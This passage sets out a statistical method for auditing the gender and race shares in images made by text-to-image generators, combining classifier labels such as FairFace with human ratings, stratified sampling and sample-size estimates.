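DeepFace's labels alone give the narrowest margin and the only wrong answer. Adding them to the human labels narrows the human-only margin slightly. The better classifier narrows it so much that people would have to label about 3,300 images to reach the same margin without it. If a classifier is so poor that its labels add more noise than information, the auditor can multiply f by a weight between 0 and 1 in both sums, where 0 means using only the human labels.

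The auditor can sample a larger fraction of some groups of images than of others. For Proteus, the auditor could have people check all 30 or so of the 1,000 neutral images that FairFace labelled female, plus 370 of the 970 that it labelled male. Each of those 370 would then count as 970/370, or about 2.6, images. Checking them gives the auditor a chance of finding women whom FairFace labelled male. Images in which the detector found no face should form a separate group, so the auditor has to save them instead of replacing them.

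The raters shouldn't see the prompt, the generator's name or the classifier's label, and they need a "can't tell" option. When they disagree about an image, y can be the share of raters who saw a woman. The same method works for race, so an auditor could estimate how often viewers see Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces without first merging the groups. FairFace's labels would reduce the margin of error very little for these groups, so most of the precision would have to come from the human ratings.

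Each combination of generator and prompt needs its own validation sample, because a classifier that does well on images of happy women may fail on images of unhappy ones. With the better classifier and a sample of 400 images for each of two prompts, the difference between the two prompts' shares has a margin of about ±2.4 points. Sampling 400 images for each of the 56 combinations in Wei and colleagues' audit would take 22,400 images. One person could label them in about 19 hours at three seconds per face, the speed of the audit's raters.
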